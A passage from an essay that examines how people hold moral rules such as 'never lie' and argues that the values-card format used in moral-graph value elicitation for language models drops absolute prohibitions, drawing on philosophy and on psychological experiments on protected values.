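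A defender of replacement could say that promises are different, since one broken promise does little damage. A person who cared about the practice would count that damage and nearly always keep her word. Rawls discusses an objection from W. D. Ross, a critic of utilitarianism, about promises that nobody else knows about. In Rawls's version, a son makes a promise to his dying father about the family estate. Breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust in promises, yet most people feel that it binds the son as much as any other promise would. If he had replaced the rule with concern for the practice, he would have no reason to keep this promise.

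Similarly, customers in a bakery might say they queue to avoid quarrels, but someone who cared only about avoiding quarrels could push in front of a person too shy to object. Fairness is a better answer, but it doesn't tell the baker whom to serve next unless she already has the rule that people are served in the order they arrive.

People can therefore accept the reason for a practice as an explanation of its rules, but not as a substitute for them. They needn't be rigid about the rules. Rawls expects a practice to allow excuses, including that keeping a promise would have had extremely severe consequences. He also notes that people understand promising somewhat differently from one another, because nobody has codified it. An interviewer could learn a good deal by asking a participant which excuses she accepts.

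### Rules that come from someone's word

A woman who avoids pork because she believes God has forbidden it may find it odd when an interviewer asks what good the rule serves, since she has already given her reason.

Reasons like hers are peremptory and content-independent, according to the British legal philosopher Hart (1997) in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay. They are peremptory because a person who gives a command wants his word to end the hearer's deliberation, not to enter it as one more consideration. Hart credits Raz's work on exclusionary reasons with helping him see this. Commands give content-independent reasons because a commander can order quite unrelated things and intend the same reason for each, namely that he ordered it. Ordinary reasons depend on what the act achieves, as when someone shuts a window because she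 is cold.

Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* describes a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when the child asks why, answers "Because I told you to." The child would have just as strong a reason to obey if the parent had told her to eat her peas, but no reason to obey a stranger who told her to go to bed. Adams concludes that the source of a command determines whether the child has a reason and how strong it is, while the content determines only what it is a reason to do.

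An interviewer could use the same variations, asking the woman whether she would still avoid pork if only a neighbour had told her to, and whether she would avoid lamb if God had forbidden that instead. If she answers no and then yes, she holds the rule because of its source. She may also believe that the ban once protected people from bad meat. But a model that learned food safety as the reason for her rule might tell her that refrigeration has made it unnecessary, and she would think the model had misunderstood her.

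Even on Hart's account, an interviewer can learn more by asking about the authority instead of the rule. Hart observes that people can accept a commander's word for different reasons. Some think the commands serve everyone's interests. Others grew up in a tradition of obedience, want to do as others do, or hope for a reward. Some may have no reason beyond a wish to please the commander. Asked why she follows God's commands, the woman may talk about gratitude or trust, which could make a good values card. That card couldn't replace the rule, because nobody could work out from her trust in God what she thinks God has forbidden.

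Adams notes that philosophers have used the opposite idea, content-dependence, to analyse advice. A mentor's advice is only as good as what the mentor recommends, so replacing a religious leader whose word is binding with "wise mentors" would turn a command into advice.

Hart also mentions God's command that Abraham sacrifice his son, which God gave to test Abraham's obedience without wanting him to carry it out. Hart doubts that this was a command in the full sense. Any good in it lay in Abraham's willingness to obey, so an interviewer who asked what the killing would enable would miss that good.

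Adams reports that philosophical anarchists such as R. P. Wolff reject such reasons because they cannot see how an autonomous person could be justified in ignoring the character of her own act and relying on someone else's will. If they are right, the woman's reason for avoiding pork doesn't justify her rule, though it is still why she follows it.

### Rules that people keep from fear or to fit in

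A shopkeeper in a small town never opens on Sundays, because his neighbours would disapprove and some would shop elsewhere. If he answered the interviewer honestly, he would say that the rule keeps him out of trouble. He would be describing a harm he avoids, and he sees nothing good in closing the shop.

Sunday closing has a respectable justification, since it gives families a day of rest together. If an interviewer asks what good the rule enables, the shopkeeper can truthfully mention family life, and he may approve a card about family life because it reads well. The card would then wrongly present the rule's justification as his motive. The interviewer would learn more by asking whether he would still close on Sundays in a city where nobody cared.

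Hart's account of threats shows how this differs from accepting a command. A commander adds a threat for people who don't accept his word as reason enough. They weigh the punishment against what they would gain by disobeying, so they continue the deliberation that the command was supposed to end. The shopkeeper weighs his neighbours' disapproval in the same way, and he will open once he minds it less than closing. "Avoid trouble with the neighbours" could replace his rule, and he would probably welcome the change. But that goal is merely instrumental, so it doesn't count as a value under MGE's definition.

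How a person came to hold a rule doesn't settle how she holds it now. Hart mentions people who adopt a general attitude of obedience because calculating each time whether disobedience was worth the risk would be too dangerous. They began obeying out of fear, but they no longer weigh each order. Similarly, someone who closes his shop on Sundays because everyone else does may also care a great deal about belonging to the town. If so, an interviewer who asks more questions will find a value, but it will concern his neighbours more than Sunday closing.

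### Prohibitions that people regard as basic

A woman didn't like her brother's novel and won't tell him she did, because that would be a lie. When the interviewer asks what good thing her rule enables, she says that lying is wrong, and she gives the same answer when it asks again.

Two theories imply that her rule has a further justification. The British philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, where people follow principles mostly learned in childhood, from a critical level, where they assess and choose those principles. As *Moral Thinking and Common Morality* (2021) recounts, he imagined "archangels", who have superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and "proles", who can only rely on sound principles and good dispositions. Ordinary people need both kinds of thinking. According to *Moral Thinking*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books,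 Hare held that intuitive principles derive from something else, whereas some philosophers treat them as the foundation of morality. Critical thinking in his sense gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, so the good behind "never lie" would be satisfying as many preferences as possible, with stronger ones counting for more.

The other theory is rule-consequentialism, which Hooker (2000) defends in *Ideal Code, Real World*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book gives his full definition, which can be put in two steps. First, let V(c) be the expected well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalise a moral code c, minus the costs of getting them to do so.

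Choose the code c with the highest V(c).

An act is wrong if and only if that code forbids it.

*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, a defence of the theory, explains why this code would contain firm prohibitions. People who tried to calculate the best act each time would often lack the information and would tend to favour themselves. Most voters, for example, believe the party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. People also need firm assurance that others won't attack them or break promises to them. So breaking a promise can be wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than keeping it. George Berkeley similarly thought in 1712 that the public benefit should decide which moral rules people have, and that people should then act on those rules directly.

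Neither theory supports replacing the prohibition with the good behind it. Hare thought people who are not archangels need firm and deep dispositions, and anyone who lies whenever a lie would do more good has abandoned Hooker's code. But Hare's separation between following everyday rules and thinking critically may be hard to maintain. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed and that people often have no rule ready for a case, so they would need critical thinking very often. If he is right, someone who follows Hare will often treat "never lie" much like a rule of thumb.

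If Hooker is nevertheless right, the interviewer's question has a true answer, roughly that a society goes better when its members refuse to lie. The woman could accept this as a fact about her rule. But improving society wasn't her reason for refusing to flatter her brother, and she might still refuse if someone proved that a little more flattery would make everyone happier. If she believes that the prohibition has no exceptions, she can't accept that the theory justifies her rule, because the claim that a wrong act may do "somewhat more good" leaves room for a lie when far more is at stake.

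Rule-consequentialists have their own reasons to take her certainty seriously. One argument for their theory starts from the claim that morality aims to produce good consequences. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* finds several weaknesses in this argument, including that the theory whose acceptance would do the most good need not be the correct one. The alternative is to test moral theories against firm convictions, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, and no theory inspires enough confidence to override these. On this approach, a conviction counts as support for the theory that explains it.

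Hare's view leaves room for a third participant, who thinks there is an explanation but can't give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes a person who holds that lying is wrong and doesn't doubt that something makes it wrong, but can't say what. The interviewer's question makes sense to her, and she may welcome help answering it. When a participant gives no reason, the interviewer can't tell from that alone whether they believe there is an explanation or think there is nothing more to explain. It would have to ask, and treat the reply with care, since psychologists have found that people sometimes invent reasons when asked for them.

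### Five ways to hold "never lie"

A participant who tells the chatbot "never lie" could be holding the rule in any of these ways, and the words don't show which.

| How she holds "never lie" | Honest answer to the interviewer's question | Could the answer replace the rule? | Could she accept the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a rule of thumb | Lies usually cause more trouble than they save | Yes, if whoever applies it judges well | Yes, in most cases |
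| As part of a practice, such as giving evidence in court | Courts can't reach the truth if witnesses decide when to lie | No, since a witness who aimed at the right verdict might lie to get it | No, though she can accept it as an explanation |
| Because God commands it | God forbids lying | No, since it names a source and not a good | No |
| From fear or to fit in | People would find out and think less of her | Yes, but it isn't a value | Yes, perhaps with relief |
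| As basic | It would be a lie | No, since it only restates the rule | There is nothing to exchange |

Asking what good a rule serves reveals the participant's motive when the rule is a rule of thumb. When the rule belongs to a practice, the question reveals a real good, but the interviewer has to record it alongside the rule. When the rule is a command, the question is about the wrong thing, though asking about the authority behind the command may reveal a value. When the participant follows the rule out of fear, there is no value behind it, and the interviewer is right to look for one elsewhere in her life. When the rule is a basic prohibition, she has no further motive to report, even if Hare or Hooker is right about what justifies the rule.

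A chatbot interviewer could find out why a participant holds a rule, such as one against lying, by asking what would make her give it up. Someone who treats it as a rule of thumb will describe cases where it gives bad results, and someone who fears being caught will say she would lie if nobody could find out. A religious participant may say she would give up the rule if she learned that God had never forbidden lying. A participant who regards the rule as basic may be unable to think of anything, and the chatbot should then write down the rule.

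## What changes when a rule is rewritten as a list of things to notice

Drawing on an idea of Edelman's, a chatbot following MGE rewrites a participant's rule as a list of things to notice instead of recording it in her words. In *What the Hell are Values Part 2*, he takes the guideline "be honest with friends", which looks like an instruction about how to act, and rewrites it as an instruction to attend to opportunities for honesty when you are with friends.

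Edelman thinks people use the list of things to notice when they improvise. "Be honest" doesn't tell a man at dinner with an old friend what to look for, so Edelman offers more precise readings. The man might attend to what he feels about each subject that comes up, and to letting the feeling show. Or he might attend to any false impression he is giving or trying to give. For Edelman, "being honest" is shorthand for some such way of paying attention, so two people who both value honesty may attend to different things and have a lot to teach each other.

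Rewriting a rule as a list of things to notice can add concerns that the rule leaves out. Suppose a man asks a friend what she thought of his play. It bored her, but she says, truthfully, that the lighting was extraordinary. She has kept the rule "never lie", but if she also watches for false impressions, she will notice that he now thinks she enjoyed the evening.

A prohibition is harder to rewrite than a positive guideline like "be honest with friends." "Never lie to friends" becomes something like "when you're with friends, attend to falsehoods you might be about to say." Edelman turns the positive guideline's direction of attention into a statement about the world, that what's important with friends is opportunities to be honest. The same step would turn the prohibition into "what's important with friends is falsehoods", which makes no sense until someone adds that falsehoods should be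 avoided. A direction of attention specifies where to look, but not whether to welcome or avoid what is found there.

People can also attend to only a few things at once, but they can keep many prohibitions without thinking about them. Edelman chose to collect policies of attention partly because they compete with one another, and prohibitions rarely do. A woman can keep "never lie" and "never steal" all afternoon while thinking about her garden, and she needs to think about lying only when a lie occurs to her. An interviewer who records her prohibition as one more thing to attend to wrongly treats it as competing for her attention.

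### What an honesty card has room for

Klingefjord and colleagues print three honesty cards, which list more than the one habit that Klingefjord gave each of the honest people in his talk:

- "Epistemic Humility" also lists the humility of admitting what one doesn't understand, the clarity of separating facts from speculation, and the sense of purpose in refining a belief after meeting counter-evidence.
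- "Honest Exchange" also lists details that do justice to a topic, chances to admit the limits of one's knowledge, and openings for the other person to share theirs.
- "Embodied Authenticity" also lists moments when words resonate or clash with an inner sense of truth, opportunities to speak from the heart, and the settled feeling that follows.

These are good descriptions, and someone who knew the three people well could probably match each of them to their card. But it would be much harder to predict from the cards what any of them would do after noticing a falsehood. Suppose a woman whose card is "Embodied Authenticity" tells her grandmother that she loves a hideous jumper, and feels the words clash with her inner sense of truth. She has attended to what her card lists whether she then takes the compliment back or feels a pang and lets it stand.

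Each card also has a one-line summary worded as an instruction. Hers is to speak and act in line with her authentic self, "even when it's hard", which is closer to a firm commitment than most of the items below it. But the method makes little use of the summary, and the software compares only the lists when it searches for similar cards.

A card also has no place to record who must follow the value, or toward whom. One woman may think that she herself mustn't lie, another that nobody may lie, and a third that people mustn't lie to those who trust them. The moral graph attaches a context to each link between cards, such as "When advising someone in distress", but the context doesn't specify who has to be honest or with whom.

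Edelman's examples show that a policy of attention can include what to do next. One reading of honesty in his 2021 draft is to attend to false impressions that a listener may get "and head them off with a disclaimer". The items on the three printed cards don't include an action to take.

### A choice between truth and comfort

A small calculation shows how much the missing ending matters. Suppose the dying man asks whether his estranged son has called, and the son has not. Let w be the weight that the person at his bedside puts on honesty, and let s be the comfort a lie would give him. The truth would also give him a little comfort, say 2, because he would hear it from someone who cares about him.

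Truth: w + 2

Lie: s

Someone who weighs honesty against comfort will lie when the lie's comfort, s, is greater than w + 2. With w = 5, the truth scores 7, so they will tell the truth if s is 6 and lie if s is 8. Someone who never lies rules out lying whatever the value of s, then looks for the kindest true thing to say.

| Person at the bedside | s = 6 | s = 8 | s = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs honesty at 5 | Truth | Lie | Lie |
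| Weighs honesty at 50 | Truth | Truth | Lie |
| Never lies | Truth | Truth | Truth |

All three may notice the same things, so the same card would fit them all.

The format therefore drops both the weights some people give their values and the refusals of others, but dropping a refusal can lead to more disagreement. If a model learned honesty from someone who weighs it at 5 and ended up weighing it at 6, the two would disagree only when s was between 7 and 8. If a model learned honesty from the woman who never lies and gave it any finite weight, it would lie whenever s was large enough, even though she never would.

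Questions about her past may not reveal the difference, because few people face a case like s = 60. Someone who weighs honesty at 50 and someone who would never lie could have identical histories. An interviewer has to ask what they would do if far more were at stake. The answers may show that fewer people would refuse to lie at every s than say they would "never" lie, but experiments would have to test this.

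### When the software counts two people as one

MGE's software merges cards that express the same value, because Klingefjord and colleagues want anyone to be able to check which group shares that value. The 500 people in the trial ended up with 85 distinct values between them.

When the software finds a stored card whose list resembles a new participant's, a prompted language model judges whether the two pass all of these tests:

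- Someone following one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards.

Suppose a stored card came from a man who weighs honesty at 5, and a woman who never lies finishes her interview with the same list. Because the lists match, the cards pass the tests of attention and detail, and only the test about what each person would feel could separate them. She might feel that his card leaves out her "never". But the model would have to predict this, and if it is given only the cards, as the paper's description suggests, it has no basis for predicting it, because her draft leaves out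 the "never" too.

She can still object when the software shows her the stored card. When Klingefjord and colleagues later asked participants about their merged cards, 95% felt well represented. This is good evidence about merging in general but weaker evidence about a case like hers, because the card accurately describes what she notices, and she would have to object to an omission without her own draft beside it.

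A defender could reply that the man and the woman attend to different things, because he has to consider how much comfort a lie would bring and she, having ruled the lie out, doesn't. That is true of some people who keep the rule, and for them the test of attention works as intended. But she may see how much the lie would comfort the old man and set that reason aside, as in Raz's account of exclusionary reasons. The man's concern for comfort may also be on a separate card about kindness, which leaves two identical cards about honesty.

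The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a different test in 2023. Two values could count as identical, whatever their wording, if they "would lead to the same choices in the same situation". This separates the man from the woman once someone considers a situation with s = 8. But it could merge a woman who never lies because God forbids it with a man who never lies out of respect for his listener. That would be right for a method that collects rules, because they keep the same rule, but a mistake for one that collects what people find meaningful, because they attend to quite different things. A process could merge cards only if they pass both kinds of test, though this would leave more cards with fewer people behind each one.

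### Balancing honesty with something else

Merging affects how many people support a card. Whether the card influences a model depends on the links between cards, some of which record that one value balances another with further concerns. In the 2023 proposal, the wiser of two considerations was the "more comprehensive" one, so a model could consider it alone.

The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered* (2004), she starts with everyday judgements, such as a choice between two careers. Deep-sea diving is more exciting and selling car insurance is more secure, yet a person may still judge one of them better "all things considered". Chang suggests that this phrase is a placeholder for a more comprehensive value, sometimes nameless, that includes excitement and security and determines how they relate. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*,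 she argues that such nameless values also help to settle conflicts between morality and a person's own interests.

Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to honesty and tact. When the two conflict, people may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person they are talking to, that explains when and why to put one ahead of the other.

Chang's proposal, put this way, doesn't require each part of a comprehensive value to outweigh the others in some cases. Such a value could always put honesty ahead of comfort, so that a person looks for comfort only among the true answers. Someone who never lies could accept that value as wiser than a blunt honesty that ignores the listener. She must reject any balance that permits the lie at s = 8, because it would replace her commitment with the one the man already has.

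Chang's account also makes the gap in the card more serious. If a comprehensive value determines how its parts relate, that relation is the most important thing to record about it. A card called "Respectful Honesty" might list chances to tell the truth and signs that the listener is hurt, but not which takes priority when they conflict. Some participants would vote for it thinking that honesty always takes priority, and others thinking that it sometimes doesn't.

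Okapal, a critic of Chang, summarises her view as the claim that in any choice situation a single comprehensive value indicates the rational choice. The moral graph works similarly, one context at a time. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model by identifying the moral context at each point in a conversation and retrieving the highest-ranked value for that context. People or another model would then rate how well each answer follows that value.

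Under this procedure, a card that comes second in a context has no effect on the answer there. That suits a value like curiosity, which can be applied on a better occasion. But if most participants judge "Respectful Honesty" wiser than a card about never deceiving anyone, their votes shift support from the strict card to the balanced one, and the strict card might never be used to train the model.

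### Criteria that exclude options

The theories of choice behind the cards accommodate prohibitions better than the cards do. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on research into how people assemble a set of options and search through it. In that research, a criterion can exclude an option, which is how a person who never lies uses the question "would this be a lie?"

Their restaurant example already contains such a criterion. A person choosing where to meet a friend drops the closed restaurants before comparing the others, because a more intimate dining room can't make up for a restaurant being closed. If a merely practical criterion can exclude options, so can a criterion that a person regards as part of living well.

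Edelman's account of constitutive judgements gives some support to this reply. A woman who has concluded that lies have no place in friendship has settled the matter in advance, much like the honest friend in his example. But Edelman uses the idea to explain how people adopt policies of attention. On a strict reading, she has decided in advance to look out for honesty, but not what to do when a lie would be kinder.

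A few words on the card could settle that question. Hers might include "FALSEHOODS I might be about to say, which I rule out whatever they would achieve." The interviewer would only need to ask what she notices, as it usually does, and then what she does about it. The man's card might instead include "FALSEHOODS I might be about to say, which I avoid unless the truth would be cruel." Participants and software could then tell the two cards apart.

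### Whether a constraint is a very heavy weight

Another defence is that exclusion is a form of weighing, because a constraint is only a very heavy weight. Moral philosophers have a version of this dispute, over whether one can restate every moral view, including views with constraints, as an instruction to bring about the best outcome.

In the example, a threshold constraint is easy to restate as a weight. A woman who refuses to lie until the lie would bring a comfort of more than 20 makes the same choices as someone who gives honesty a weight of 18, since the truth itself brings a comfort of 2. An absolute constraint is harder to restate. If comfort can never exceed 100, a weight of 99 is enough, because the truth then scores 101. If comfort has no upper limit, no weight is high enough, and we have to rank outcomes first by whether she lies and use comfort only to break ties.

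The colleague won't tell one lie to stop five salesmen from lying. The ranking can match her refusal only if it places an outcome in which she lies now below one in which other people tell any number of lies. Each salesman who held the same constraint would need a different ranking, with his own lie at the bottom.

James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that any moral view can take the form of maximising something, provided that different people may have different rankings of outcomes. He thought the more important division was between views that give everyone the same aims and views that don't. Douglas Portmore recommended such restatements in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) because they agree with ordinary convictions about constraints and keep the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome one can.

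In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown objected that "maximising the good" has no content if every moral view counts as doing it. He proposed a narrower definition, which requires among other things that everyone share the same ranking of outcomes, and showed that some moral views don't fit it. A constraint against one's own lies is a natural example, since it depends on each person having a separate ranking.

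The dispute helps a defender of the cards less than one might expect. Even if Dreier is right, the restated constraint is a ranking, and a values card doesn't contain one. The restatement also preserves a person's choices but not how she reaches them. The woman at the bedside could choose as the two-step ranking prescribes without ever thinking about rankings, and a card is meant to record what she has in mind when she chooses.

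The restatement is more useful to developers at the training stage. Training pushes a model toward higher scores, so any prohibition instilled by training has to affect the score. Suppose a rater using an honesty card gives 7 out of 10 to a kind answer that contains one small lie, and 6 to a clumsy answer that is true. The rater has let kindness make up for a lie. If raters instead place every answer that contains a lie below every answer that doesn't, they are using the two-step ranking, and the score matches what the participant meant. The trained model might still break the rule.

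### Which losses a longer card could repair

Most of what the format leaves out of one person's answer would fit in a few more lines on the card:

- **Response:** whether she rules out what she notices, gives it weight, or mentions it to the other person.
- **Limits:** whether anything would change that response, and roughly how much would have to be at stake.
- **Scope:** whether the commitment binds her alone, everyone, or the chatbot, and towards whom.

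Participants can already ask for changes to a card until they are satisfied, so they could correct these lines too. The interview would take longer than it did in the trial, where half the participants finished the whole process within 15 minutes. Some people would have no answer about limits, and the card should be able to record that.

The same lines would improve the steps that follow. Software could compare people's responses and limits before merging their cards, or go back to the 2023 test and check whether both people would make the same choice in a few situations, including at least one with very high stakes. Participants comparing an older value with a supposedly wiser one could see whether the newer value would allow, for a large enough benefit, something the older one ruled out.

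A longer card wouldn't fix the procedure that retrieves the winning value for each context. To make a refusal apply in every context its holder had in mind, developers would have to store it outside the ranking and check answers against it first, much as Edelman and colleagues suggest that norms could filter an agent's plans. The developers would then have to decide whose refusals to store. If one participant would never lie to the dying man and 499 others would be willing to, few people would think her rule should bind a chatbot that talks to all 500.

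Refusals also accumulate, because each one only removes possible answers. A model that respected every prohibition from 500 people might have to leave many questions unanswered. Developers would need a test for deciding which refusals to adopt. One candidate is the agreement across opposing camps that Huang and colleagues required of the Pol.is statements. A rule that failed the test would still be on the participant's own card, where anyone auditing the process could find it.

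## How people who hold rules reason, in psychological experiments

To record the limits of a commitment on a values card, an interviewer has to ask whether anything would make the participant break it. The answer may depend on how the interviewer words the question, and a participant who has never considered it may form a view on the spot. Psychologists have studied these problems since the 1990s, though mostly with rules about forests, money and human life, and less often with rules about lying.

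### Values that people refuse to trade

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people won't trade for other things, especially money. Someone who says that no economic gain could justify clearing an ancient forest holds a protected value. They proposed that such values come from deontological rules, which require or forbid certain kinds of action regardless of the overall results. On this account, people object to taking part in the act as well as to its results.

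Researchers tested the idea in five studies by asking people several questions about each of many values, or how much they would pay to prevent some harmful action. When people resisted trading a value, they also tended to say that the amount of damage made no difference, that their own involvement mattered, and that they had a moral obligation. They tended to be angry at the thought of the trade and to deny that anyone needed to make it. These patterns appeared even when the experimenters couldn't tell which values a participant was answering about, so people weren't just trying to look principled.

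One of the questions about involvement closely resembles the puzzle of telling one lie to prevent five. As Lim and Baron describe it, the participant can buy the last share on special offer in a company that does the thing he objects to. If he declines, somebody else will buy it, and the price won't change. A person who only wanted fewer forests destroyed would have no reason to decline. But *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports that people with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy such shares. They are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. They treat the rule as a limit on what they themselves do, which is how Nozick described a side constraint.

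Lim and Baron found the same properties among 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States. All of them answered in English, and those in Asia came mainly from universities, so the study covers a narrower range of people than the three countries suggest. Still, an interviewer who hears "never" should take seriously that the speaker may mean a constraint, and shouldn't rewrite it as a wish for less of something.

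### Asking for an exception

Baron and Leshner wanted to know whether people who say "never" have thought about what it commits them to. They likened such statements to "all apples are red", which people may accept until someone asks them to think of a green one.

In the first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, including building a water system with lead pipes and doctors taking organs from dying patients without consent. Students said whether each act was never acceptable or could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify the acts they had ruled out, and invited them to change their answers. Two later experiments put similar questions to people online.

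| Experiment | Participants | "Never" at first | What happened when they looked for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 50 students | 57% of answers | They found one for 53% of their "nevers" and gave up about 10% of all of them |
| Online, with more answers to choose from | 46 people | 57% of answers | They found one for 34%; of these, they gave up 40% |
| Online, with some items left unchallenged | 63 people | About half of answers | "Never" fell from 48% to 34% on challenged items and stayed the same on the others, among people who had both kinds |

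The last experiment shows most clearly what the interviewer can expect. Participants had to look for exceptions to 51 of their "nevers". In 18 cases they could think of none and kept the rule. In 17 they found one and gave up the rule. In the other 16 they wrote down an exception but still said afterwards that no benefit could be great enough to justify breaking the rule.

Those 16 answers may look contradictory because "never acceptable" has several meanings. In another online experiment, Baron and Leshner let 50 people choose one or more of a set of more precise statements, partly drawn from utilitarian philosophers such as Hare. For 38% of the items, participants couldn't imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. For 28%, they said it was unacceptable as a general rule, with exceptions if people were sure enough. For 9%, they thought that justified cases exist but that people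 can't recognise them, so it is best never to act. For 7%, they could imagine a justified case but thought it didn't happen in the real world.

Someone who says "never lie" could mean any of the four statements. She might think no lie could be right, or she might think it right to lie to a murderer but not expect to face one. She might also think some lies are right but trust no one, including herself, to pick them out. An interviewer who offers these statements as choices learns more than one who asks only whether she really means "never".

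Baron and Leshner's instructions also pushed people towards finding exceptions. They told participants that many people say "never" and that some could probably imagine a large enough benefit if they tried. Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers. Baron and Leshner hoped that such questioning would help governments compare costs and benefits, and described it as a kind of cognitive therapy. That is a reasonable aim in a negotiation, but an interviewer who is supposed to record people's values would be changing them. Participants kept two-thirds of the challenged "nevers" despite this pressure, which is some evidence that they meant them.

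### Violations that are small or unlikely

An absolute constraint shouldn't weaken because the forbidden outcome is unlikely or small in scale. Baron and Leshner also tested this, by asking 49 people to act as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might, for example, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but it might also kill one in every million people who ate it or make a wild plant extinct. Participants saw many combinations of the chances of benefit and harm.

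Some people said that a particular harm was unacceptable at any level. They still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of the harm was one in ten million, but only 7.5% of the time when the chance was one in ten. People who hadn't ruled out the harm approved the wheat 86% and 34% of the time, respectively. The rule made a large difference, but many people applied it only when the danger was big enough to notice.

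The participants may have treated one in ten million as zero. To check, Baron and Leshner gave 52 other people harms that varied in number of occurrences, from 1 to 125, as well as in probability. Both mattered, and the number of occurrences mattered about as much to people with protected values as to others.

A lie isn't a risk in this sense, because the speaker knows that what she says is false, but some lies are more serious than others. A participant who says "never lie" may have had serious deceptions in mind, and may tell her grandmother that an ugly jumper is lovely without feeling that she broke her rule. Philosophers usually test a constraint by raising the stakes until it no longer seems to hold, as in the case of a murderer at the door who asks where his victim is hiding. These experiments suggest that an interviewer should also ask about cases too minor for the rule to cover.

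People with two absolute rules also have to decide what to do when the rules clash. Baron and Leshner had 52 people imagine that they were the US president and had to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. In an average of 66% of the clashes between protected programmes, participants thought it would not be wrong to sacrifice either one to save the other. In 23% of these clashes, they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for programmes they hadn't protected. Some interview participants asked about the murderer will likewise say that they would shut the door or change the subject. The interviewer then has to ask again with those options ruled out, or accept that the interview hasn't tested the rule in its hardest case.

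### Questions that offend

Some people will resent the question itself. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. They argued that people consider even thinking about such a trade corrupting, much as a man who works out the price of his friendship seems a poor friend.

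In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he chose between spending $1,000,000 to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, and spending it on other hospital needs. In another, he had one liver and chose whether to give it to Johnny or another sick boy. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he decided after long thought. The table gives their average outrage at his decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

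| | Johnny or money: saved Johnny | Johnny or money: kept the money | Johnny or another boy: saved Johnny | Johnny or another boy: saved the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided quickly | 1.51 | 5.14 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Decided after long thought | 3.43 | 5.71 | 3.05 | 3.33 |

When Robert had to choose between money and Johnny's life and saved Johnny, readers were much angrier with him if he had needed time to decide. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking his time. Participants who read about the choice between money and a life were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, perhaps because they felt they had something to make up for.

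An interviewer who asks "How much comfort would justify a lie?" may be asking a committed truth-teller to do what these readers condemned Robert for doing. The truth-teller might refuse to answer because she has thought about it and concluded that no amount would justify a lie, or because she thinks only an unprincipled person would discuss the trade-off. Kant's man, who is indignant at merely being asked whether he will tell the truth, could have either reason. Asking her to choose between honesty and another serious duty, such as protecting a friend, is less insulting and more informative.

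But wording can also lead people to make exceptions to their rules. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) concluded that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. A later summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, reports that people with protected values attend more to quantity when the task directs them to net benefits.

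In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin gave people environmental scenarios and described the same outcomes as either gains or losses. The description strongly affected the answers of people with few protected values, while those with strong ones gave the same answers either way. Their protected values were also linked more to duties to act than to prohibitions, contrary to earlier findings. An interviewer could use this method by asking about the same lie twice, describing it first as sparing a man pain and later as deceiving him. A participant who gives the same answer both times probably holds a settled view.

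People also rely less on moral rules when they compare options. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged both choices together, their ratings depended on the total harm and not on whether the harm was done or allowed. OpenAI's collective alignment study asked participants to rank four responses side by side, which may have made them seem less attached to rules than they would have in an interview.

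### Breaking a rule and doing wrong

People can also believe that an act breaks a moral rule without thinking it wrong. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing a man into its path to save the same five. Some psychologists attributed the difference to the emotional force of pushing someone. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon found the same difference in two experiments that used scenarios with little emotional force, which suggests that rules play a part. In a third experiment, participants distinguished between whether an action broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered.

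Participants who say that some lies are permissible may therefore still think that every lie breaks a rule. An interviewer who records only their overall verdicts cannot distinguish a man who tells a kind lie and thinks he has overridden a real prohibition from one who thinks there was no prohibition to override. Korsgaard's host, who may lie to the murderer but could appropriately regret it, is an example of the first.

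A person might also follow a rule for a less interesting reason, because she prefers to do nothing. In the usual dilemmas, refusing to push the man means both keeping the rule against killing and staying still. In 2017 Bertram Gawronski and colleagues separated these by writing four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm either forbids or requires the action, and its benefits are either greater or smaller than its costs. In their model, C is the chance that consequences determine the answer. If they don't, N is the chance that the norm does. If neither does, I is the chance that the person simply prefers not to act. The chance that someone acts is then:

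Norm forbids acting, benefits greater: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Norm forbids acting, benefits smaller: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Norm requires acting, benefits greater: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Norm requires acting, benefits smaller: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

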